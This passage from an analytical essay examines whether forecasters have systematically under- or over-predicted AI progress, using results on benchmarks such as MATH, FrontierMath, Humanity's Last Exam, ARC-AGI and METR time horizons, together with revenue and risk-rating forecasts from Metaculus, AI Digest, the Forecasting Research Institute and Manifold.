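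Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose average accuracy would have ranked at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

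However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extrapolated the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

This result makes the forecasters look worse than a rule that requires no knowledge, but it is weak evidence about AI forecasting. The simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, such as attacks with biological weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. For a benchmark record, no change is the lowest possible forecast. On MATH and MMLU, it would have been further below the actual result than any forecast that predicted some improvement but too little.

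The participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including how worried they were about AI. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Forecasts from the institute's expert panel

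The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and forecasters might have adjusted since. We can check this with the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and some comparisons also include members of the public.

In the survey of November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

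A reader replied that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the best four models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the total that AI systems had solved. The reader thought AI had improved less overall than the rise in the best single score, from 7% to 33%, suggested.

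Luck also matters with so few problems. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about once in 21 tries, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for one system's score. But a record is the best of many attempts. If five such systems had independent results, at least one would score that high more than a fifth of the time. Real systems attempt the same problems, so their results are not independent, but the example shows how the record on a small test can exceed what any system reliably achieves.

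The forecast was still too low, because the question is about the best score. The institute notes that it will resolve at 33% or higher even if systems do worse on later sets of problems, and a good forecaster would have allowed for a lucky record. But the objection does weaken the case that forecasters underestimated AI's programming ability in general. Like Todd's FrontierMath error, this miss could also show up before the forecast year was over.

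Forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters, the group that had been most pessimistic in 2022, now expected rapid progress on this benchmark, to at least 60% by 2030.

### The forecast that AI would beat the forecasters

The panel also forecast progress on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark of how accurately AI systems predict real events. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group's accuracy by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters had expected progress on MATH and MMLU later than experts did, but they expected it sooner on ForecastBench.

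The institute described them as the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the word, because many of those who gave early dates also thought an AI victory would mean little. The human standard had been fixed in 2024, while AI systems kept improving. Many of the questions concerned weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment. Researchers also tested several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass the mark by chance. But one superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

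According to Good Judgment, superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system in February 2026 on questions taken from prediction markets. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May on questions generated from datasets, and one system now also ranked above them on market questions, which often call for judgment about unusual events.

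Parity is not quite the victory the panel had forecast, and "likely" leaves room for doubt. If AI systems clearly pass the standard soon, all three groups' forecasts will have been too late, the superforecasters' by about two years and the public's by about seven.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. It points out that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but these conditions matter when judging whether AI forecasts better than a good human team. They matter much less for judging the panel, which was forecasting when AI would pass this particular standard, with all its weaknesses. Superforecasters had named those weaknesses as reasons to expect an early date,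 but the median forecast was still probably too late.

### Have forecasters raised their expectations?

Forecasters' revisions can also reveal a bias before any question resolves. People who expect to raise a forecast next year should raise it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should average about zero over time. If a forecaster keeps revising upward, the earlier forecasts were too low.

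The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panellists' forecasts from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. Both times, panellists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

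On average, the superforecasters raised their answers almost twice as much as the experts did, which fits the tournament's finding that they had underestimated AI by more. But many answers moved the other way. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Everyone had seen the same nine months of news, so the 264 responses are closer to one upward revision than to 264 independent ones. It would take several more upward revisions, over other periods, to suggest that forecasters habitually underestimate AI.

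The scale measures social impact rather than benchmark performance, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040. In the 2026 survey, panellists also forecast near-term progress in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a skilled human if an AI system can complete it at a stated success rate. Those forecasts are a better test of whether the panel has corrected the 2022 underestimates, because they concern measured performance and can be scored much sooner.

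## Does the bias remain when every forecast in a set is counted?

Hypermind's contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament each covered only a few benchmarks, and language models set most of the records. Other sets of AI questions are larger and more varied, and analysts have checked, question by question, whether the forecasts in some of them were too low or too high.

### The Metaculus tournament

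The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed had 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions covered the best scores on various benchmarks, computing power, the number of new papers in particular fields of AI research, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasters had to predict between six months and more than six years ahead. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, with prize money at stake. Prieto used Metaculus's pooled forecast as it stood when each question closed.

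He calculated the outcome percentile for every question and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for an even spread. At every point p on the percentile scale, the analyst compares the share of results that landed at or below p with the share that should have, which is p itself. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |actual share at or below p − p|

With 69 independent questions, Prieto could reject an even spread at the 5% level only if D exceeded about 1.36/√69, or 0.16. It didn't, so he found no overall bias.

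A test this coarse could miss a fair amount of miscalibration. If 65% of the results had been above the median forecast, the gap at the midpoint would have been 0.15, too small for the test to detect. Prieto also found that when a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to be below its 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only a fifth of the results below the median would be that low. If half of the 69 results were below the median, more than a quarter of the whole set must have been in the bottom tenth, which is again a gap of at least 0.15. So the test result is compatible with some very overconfident forecasts of fast progress.

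The differences between subjects were clearer. Forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and papers, and the 95% interval for the average percentile on benchmarks did not overlap with the intervals for the other two. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, by an amount that chance could explain, and their interval overlapped with the one for benchmarks by only two percentage points. These intervals assume that the questions are independent, so they are probably too narrow.

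Prieto doesn't report how many of the 69 questions were about benchmarks, but he wrote in reply to a reader that the other categories had fewer questions. If he meant resolved questions, at least 18 must have been about benchmarks, because with only 17, the other three categories could have had at most 16 each, for a total of 65.

He told the same reader that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He did not assume this would continue, because he expected forecasters to learn from the experience, as he had. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the set contains little evidence about forecasts made since then.

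The biggest benchmark surprises in this set did not depend on a paper published the day before the deadline, as Minerva's score on MATH did, so they are harder to dismiss as accidents of timing. The overestimates of computing power are weaker evidence about AI progress. The largest came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto attributes to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Other questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of those machines had no graphics chips. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. The tournament is therefore better evidence that forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores than that they overpredicted other AI progress.

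### Earlier Metaculus questions

Two years before Prieto, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) reviewed the 64 AI questions that had resolved on Metaculus by then. It found weak evidence of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting more progress than occurred. Dillon used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid giving credit for forecasts made when the answer was nearly known.

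Most of the evidence comes from 41 yes-or-no questions, nearly all about whether some development would happen by a given date. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts unbiased, 11 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The 25th-percentile forecasts, which were more sceptical, implied about 13.7, and on the same assumptions 11 or fewer would happen 25% of the time. Dillon thought progress on different questions was probably correlated, which would make a shortfall from the median forecasts this large more likely than 2.5%.

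Some of the developments did not happen for reasons that had little to do with AI's capabilities. In one case, nobody seemed to have attempted the task. In another, researchers had met the technical conditions but had not submitted their work to a journal, which the question also required.

The 16 numerical questions showed no bias in either direction. Eight resolved on the side of faster or less safe progress, which Dillon counted together, and eight on the other side. But only two results fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, where eight would be expected. A calibrated forecaster with 16 independent questions would do that badly about once in 480 tries. Both results inside that range were counts of papers, which forecasters could probably extrapolate from earlier years.

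The remaining seven questions asked when something would happen, and six of them resolved earlier than the median forecast. This result may exaggerate underprediction, because events that happen early are counted first, as with the Olympiad question. For all 41 date questions, including those still open, Dillon therefore checked how likely forecasters had thought each event was to happen by the time of the analysis.

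| Forecast chance that the event would have happened by July 2021 | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

The forecasts in the first three rows implied that about six to eight or nine events would happen, but only four had. Comments on one open question suggested that it should already have resolved, which would raise the count to five. Either way, including the open questions changes the apparent lean towards underprediction into a slight lean towards overprediction.

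Prieto also examined an older set of questions, which Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate part of its site. The forecasters were a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts. He found no evidence of bias in either the 23 yes-or-no questions or the 11 numerical questions that had resolved. These forecasters did much better than those in the later tournament, with an average log score of 1.766 on the numerical questions against 0.701. Dillon drew on questions from the same part of the site, so his review and this set are not independent evidence.

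In the largest review, from 2023, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus scored the site's forecasts on 152 resolved AI questions and found them clearly more accurate than those of a forecaster who knew nothing. They did not assess whether the forecasts were optimistic or pessimistic, leaving that to Dillon's review, and added that too few questions had resolved since then to tell whether his conclusions had changed.

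These results don't contradict Prieto's finding about benchmarks, because the earlier reviews mixed benchmark scores with other questions, and the 2019–2020 set was too small to divide by subject. But they are evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI. Over the same few years, much the same community seems to have predicted benchmark scores that were too low and, if anything, overestimated the chance that particular developments would happen on time.

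### Milestones in surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers also contain an uneven mix of errors. AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach a long list of milestones, such as beating the best human players at the video game StarCraft or proving new mathematical theorems. These milestones are narrower than human-level AI, so some of the predicted dates have already passed.

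Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, judged in 2023 that the experts of 2016 had been reasonably well calibrated overall. AI had progressed faster than they expected in language, including programming languages, and more slowly in games and robotics. This fits the even split between early and late that Asterisk found. Whether experts seem to underestimate or overestimate AI therefore depends on whether one looks only at the language milestones or only at the physical ones.

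The experts did worse in 2022. They answered mid-year, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class or answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

That is a serious miss on two milestones, but the blog's assessment came only about a year after the survey, too soon to identify most milestones that would arrive later than forecast. The 2016 survey's record is more balanced partly because there were seven years for errors in both directions to appear. Milestones are also more open to dispute than benchmark scores, since someone has to decide what counts as a passable history essay.

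### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best source for a recent test on benchmark scores alone is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people remained after the organisers filtered the responses (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). In all five benchmark questions, respondents forecast the best score that would be achieved by 31 December 2025.

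The respondents seemed more likely than most people to expect too much of AI in 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

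| Benchmark | Best score at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
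| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

On RE-Bench, a system scores 0 if it leaves the starting code unchanged and 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution. Scores can go above 1, so they are not percentages.

Four of the five results were above the median forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, four or more results would be above the median 19% of the time (6 of the 32 equally likely combinations of above and below), so this is weak evidence of underprediction. Correlation between the questions makes it weaker, and Epoch AI notes that systems' scores on the five benchmarks are strongly related.

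The sign test also counts a 20-point miss the same as a near-perfect forecast. On FrontierMath and RE-Bench, the difference between forecast and result was too small to mean much. If both results had fallen below the median forecast, only two of the five would have been above it. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were about 6.6 points too low on average, and Cybench accounted for most of that error.

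Several of the figures are also less solid than they look:

- On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's model o1. A respondent who added the same 27 points to the correct starting score would have forecast 72%, halving the error. The result itself comes from 39 of the 40 tasks, because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic had not reimplemented the other one.
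- On RE-Bench, the result covers only five of the seven tasks that the question named. Epoch AI thinks that newer models than the one tested might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low by more.
- On OSWorld, the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so forecasters were predicting scores on a test that no longer existed in the same form by December. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%.
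- On SWE-bench Verified, the 71.7% that OpenAI announced during the survey was the best of five attempts, which the organisers later ruled out, so anyone who built on it started too high.

### What one announcement did to the forecasts

The pooled median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but largely because it combined early forecasts that were mostly too low with later ones that were mostly too high. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

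Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it. FrontierMath would now be one of the standard examples of underprediction if the organisers had closed the survey in mid-December, but an example of overprediction if they had opened it at Christmas.

Epoch AI's author made the second kind of error. In May 2025, he expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. He later said he had read too much into o3. The starting score was also not quite comparable with the final one, because OpenAI had measured the starting score of about 25% itself, while the forecast was judged by Epoch AI's tests, which gave o3 at most 18.7%.

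The respondents were not generally overconfident. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 of them also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On average, about 81% of the ranges did. The share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is a much better record than that of Carlini's readers or the early Metaculus forecasters, though it includes only people who chose to give a range.

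People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the most successful forecasters overestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who finished third, answered a week before the o3 announcement. She expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and remarks that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Lifland reports that two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who finished 16th and 41st, did worst on RE-Bench because they expected faster progress than occurred. Another, who finished 10th, did worst on SWE-bench Verified for the same reason.

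So the people most excited about AI forecast 2025 benchmark scores fairly accurately, and slightly too low if anything. Forecasters in general may still have been biased. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. A more typical group would probably have given lower numbers and been further off. But the survey is a good reason to doubt that underprediction is unavoidable, since a large group mostly avoided it in a year of rapid progress.

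### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The 2025 survey gives more reason to doubt that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined benchmarks while its real-world effects lag behind. Prieto suggested this interpretation of the Metaculus tournament but doubted it himself.

The median respondent expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion, almost twice as much. Both figures are annualized, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to assume that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of the respondents'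 80% ranges contained the result, the worst share for any question in the survey.

The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The survey's forecasts of AI's effects on the world were therefore far too low on one measure and far too high on another.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved as yes. Only the weapons result was a real surprise, and resolving it required a judgment call. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the framework it was based on.

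### How forecasts for 2026 are doing

AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. Two other sets of forecasts from around the same time partly overlap with the survey. Cotra published hers in mid-January, and Manifold traders bet on two of the survey's questions in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* and *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The Manifold medians below are calculated from March 2026 prices.

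| Measure at the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Manifold's median | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | About 172 | 167 in September |
| Longest task AI completes half the time (METR) | 24 hours | – | At least 16 hours in May |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | – | About 3.9 months | About 4 months |

The index is close to what both forecasts implied. When Cotra wrote, the record was 154 and had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so her forecast of 169 almost exactly extended that trend. Epoch AI lists a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Another three months at the same rate would add about four points and bring the record to 171, between the two forecasts.

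Cotra changed her mind about the time horizon much sooner, writing by early March that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. When she made them, the longest horizon on record was 4 hours and 49 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours may therefore turn out too low by an amount no one can measure. She had foreseen this problem, since her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately.

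The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was more cautious still. In a 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the recent doubling time for this measure at 4.2 months, a rate that would give about 6 hours by the end of December. If the recent trend continues, the panel will have underpredicted by a wide margin, and Manifold's traders will have been about right.

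Revenue may again grow faster than expected. Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $110 billion a year by December, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Two 2026 reports, Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, together imply about $135 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI alone, although both relied on unnamed sources.

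Cotra also listed ten things that AI would or would not be able to do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. Nobody can score the full list fairly until January 2027. One forecast was that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper that a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference would publish. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written five months before the deadline, she says she decided that this forecast had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

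## Which benchmarks improved more slowly than predicted?

Hypermind's forecasters overestimated the 2022 score on CIFAR-10 robustness, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the 2023 score on MATH, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasts were at most about 7 points too high. Some 2025 forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam were too high by much more.

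### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. It consists of short-answer and multiple-choice questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote in their own fields. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. The organisers tested each question on several leading AI models and rejected any that the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers chose the final set from them. Every model scored below 10% at launch, partly because of the filter.

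*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% on its benchmark by the end of 2025, because models had recently gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on other benchmarks in a short time. One of the two works it cited for this was a report on a contest to solve ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Someone who thought the chance was only 30% could have used the word "plausible," so the statement is a poor test of whether anyone expected too much. Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold gave numerical forecasts. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) opened that March for predictions of the best score on the full exam before 2026. Two Manifold markets, *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* and *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, covered the same period. The Manifold medians below are estimates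 from the prices of different score ranges.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | When | Median | Chance of more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | After 14 people had forecast | 64.6% | Just over 75% |
| Metaculus | After 24 people had forecast | 55.4% | Over 50% |
| Manifold, first market | May 2025 | About 53% | 55% |
| Manifold, second market | May 2025 | About 44% | 37% |
| Manifold, second market | August 2025 | About 53% | 57% |
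| Manifold, first market | December 2025 | Below 50% | 11% |

Whether these forecasts were too high depends on whether the system may use tools, such as web search and a code interpreter. The tool-free score is the natural one to compare with Phan and colleagues' statement, because they tested models without tools and wanted questions that a simple internet search could not answer. Both Manifold markets also named Scale AI's leaderboard, which focuses on models without tools, as their main source.

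| Date | Best score found without tools | Best score found with tools, full exam |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 9.1% | – |
| August 2025 | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| End of 2025 | 38.3% | 50.0%, or 53.0% by Zoom's own account |
| Spring 2026 | 46.4% | 64.7% |

The August figure without tools comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The 38.3% belongs to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. It was still the highest score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard in early February, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026*. Developers may have reported slightly higher tool-free scores themselves, but no model on the official leaderboard had passed 50% by the end of 2025. The best score was still only 46.4% in Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026, which Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces.

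*Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported on 11 December that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0% with tools (search and code) and 36.6% without. The score with tools equals the authors' threshold but doesn't exceed it. The two Manifold markets would have counted that score differently, since one covered only scores above 50% and the other included exactly 50% in its 50–60% range.

The only claim of a higher score on the full exam in 2025 came from the video-call company Zoom, which reported 53.0% on 29 December. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects scores reported by developers, including Zoom. It also lists scores on the text-only questions, where xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had reached 50.7% by July. Scores on the full exam are usually lower because some of its questions include images. The prediction could therefore be said to have come true in July or late December, based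 on developers' own scores, or to have failed, based on the official leaderboard.

Scores achieved with tools may also be inflated. Copies of the questions and articles discussing them are online, so a system that searches the web may find the answers. Many developers block some of these pages, but Zoom warns that blocking only one well-known site is not enough.

Measured against scores without tools, the medians in the table from before December were about 6 to 26 points too high. A result of 38.3% was far below the first 14 Metaculus forecasters' lower quartile of 50.6%, but close to the 40th percentile at the May prices in the second Manifold market. Those traders had become less accurate by August, after Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full exam with tools. The same result would then have been below their 20th percentile. They may have given too much weight to scores with tools, which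 Scale AI's leaderboard did not measure.

All these forecasts concern one benchmark in one year, so they count as only one overprediction, and its size is uncertain. Even the Metaculus forecasts came from only about two dozen people.

### Did mistakes in the exam hold scores down?

AI models may also have scored low because some official answers were wrong. The method of choosing questions made this likely, because when an official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail and the question passes the difficulty filter. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but the organisers did not expect them to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

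Scale AI removed errors reported by the public and questions that were easy to look up, and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Some errors remained. Later that year, FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured the effect by running the same models on the text-only exam before and after correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.0% to 46.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. The gains came from the corrected questions, where Claude's score went from 20% to 50% and DeepSeek's from 8% to 47%. Models had been failing many of these because the questions or their answers were faulty.

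If the corrections had raised Gemini 3 Pro's tool-free score by 11.5 points, as they did DeepSeek's, it would have gone from 38.3% to 49.8%, just short of the 50% threshold. With Claude's smaller gain, it would have reached about 46%. Mistakes in the exam could therefore account for most of the gap between Gemini's score and 50%, but probably not all of it, and they cannot explain the whole gap to a forecast of 64.6%.

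Because of the exam's mistakes, the low official scores probably understate how much of it models could answer by the end of 2025. The forecasts were still wrong, because forecasters were predicting scores on the exam as it was. A careful forecaster would have allowed for a ceiling below 100%.

### Scores on the exam in 2026

Scores kept rising in 2026. On the full exam with tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7% in March and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% in April. The April score almost exactly matched the first Metaculus median, but came about 14 weeks after the forecast date. No system on Zoom's list had beaten that score when Zoom last updated the page on 23 July.

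Progress without tools was slower in absolute terms, and the best score Scale AI reported was still below 50% sixteen months after the statement in "Humanity's Last Exam". Forecasters on Good Judgment Open have since seen no chance that the score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard will still be below 50% by 18 December 2026. In September, the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, so the old forecasts can only be settled using the original exam.

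### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, the benchmark that Phan and colleagues used as a precedent, had been known for slow progress. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to let each object fall until it hits something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Most people can solve many of these puzzles without training. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising earlier puzzles helps little.

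The winner of a public competition in 2020 solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. By the start of 2024, the record had risen only to 33%. A new contest with large prizes raised it to 55.5% by the end of the year, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, the report by Chollet and his co-organisers that Phan and colleagues cited. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87%, using an enormous amount of computing power. A year later, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at about one 390th of the cost.

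Slow progress on ARC-AGI counts as an overprediction only if someone forecast a higher score by a particular date. People often cite those slow years against claims of rapid AI progress, but the benchmark's reputation for slow progress comes from comparison with other tests, many of which were solved much faster, and from Chollet's argument that language models lacked the ability it measured. The 85% target for the contest's main prize was not a forecast, since organisers can offer a prize for something they think unlikely.

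The record also gives little support to the argument that Phan and colleagues based on it. Scores on ARC-AGI did rise quickly, but only after about five years of slow progress. The same scores suggest that a new test can last for years if counted from the benchmark's release, but only months if counted from mid-2024. According to Epoch AI, some AI Digest respondents made a similar argument when they forecast SWE-bench Verified scores that were too high. They expected scores to keep rising quickly to about 90%, because benchmarks usually saturate fast once scores start climbing steeply.

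The next two versions of ARC-AGI also began with very low scores:

| Version | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles | Low single digits, March 2025 | 54.2%, December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |

GPT-5.2 Pro achieved the later ARC-AGI-2 score. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.1, had scored 17.6%, so most of the improvement in OpenAI's results came from a single release.

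In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays small games without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that humans can solve all of them. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in July. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that let it use OpenAI's own methods for managing what it remembers during a game. The foundation treats the 62.7% result as the one to compare with other models, so scores have risen from 0.5% at launch to 62.7%.

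The launch scores were low mostly because the designers were looking for tasks that systems at the time could not do, so the low scores are not evidence of overprediction either.

### The date of "weakly general AI"

Metaculus users have also been moving one of the best-known AI forecasts later. The question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* requires a single system that can do all of the following:

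- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, to the standard of a contest called the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
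- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

In August 2025, the median date was April 2027. By late July 2026, 11 months later, it had slipped 16 months to August 2028. Sarma and colleagues report the opposite trend over a longer period, with forecasts based on Metaculus's criteria for weak and strong general AI going from about 50 years away to about five.

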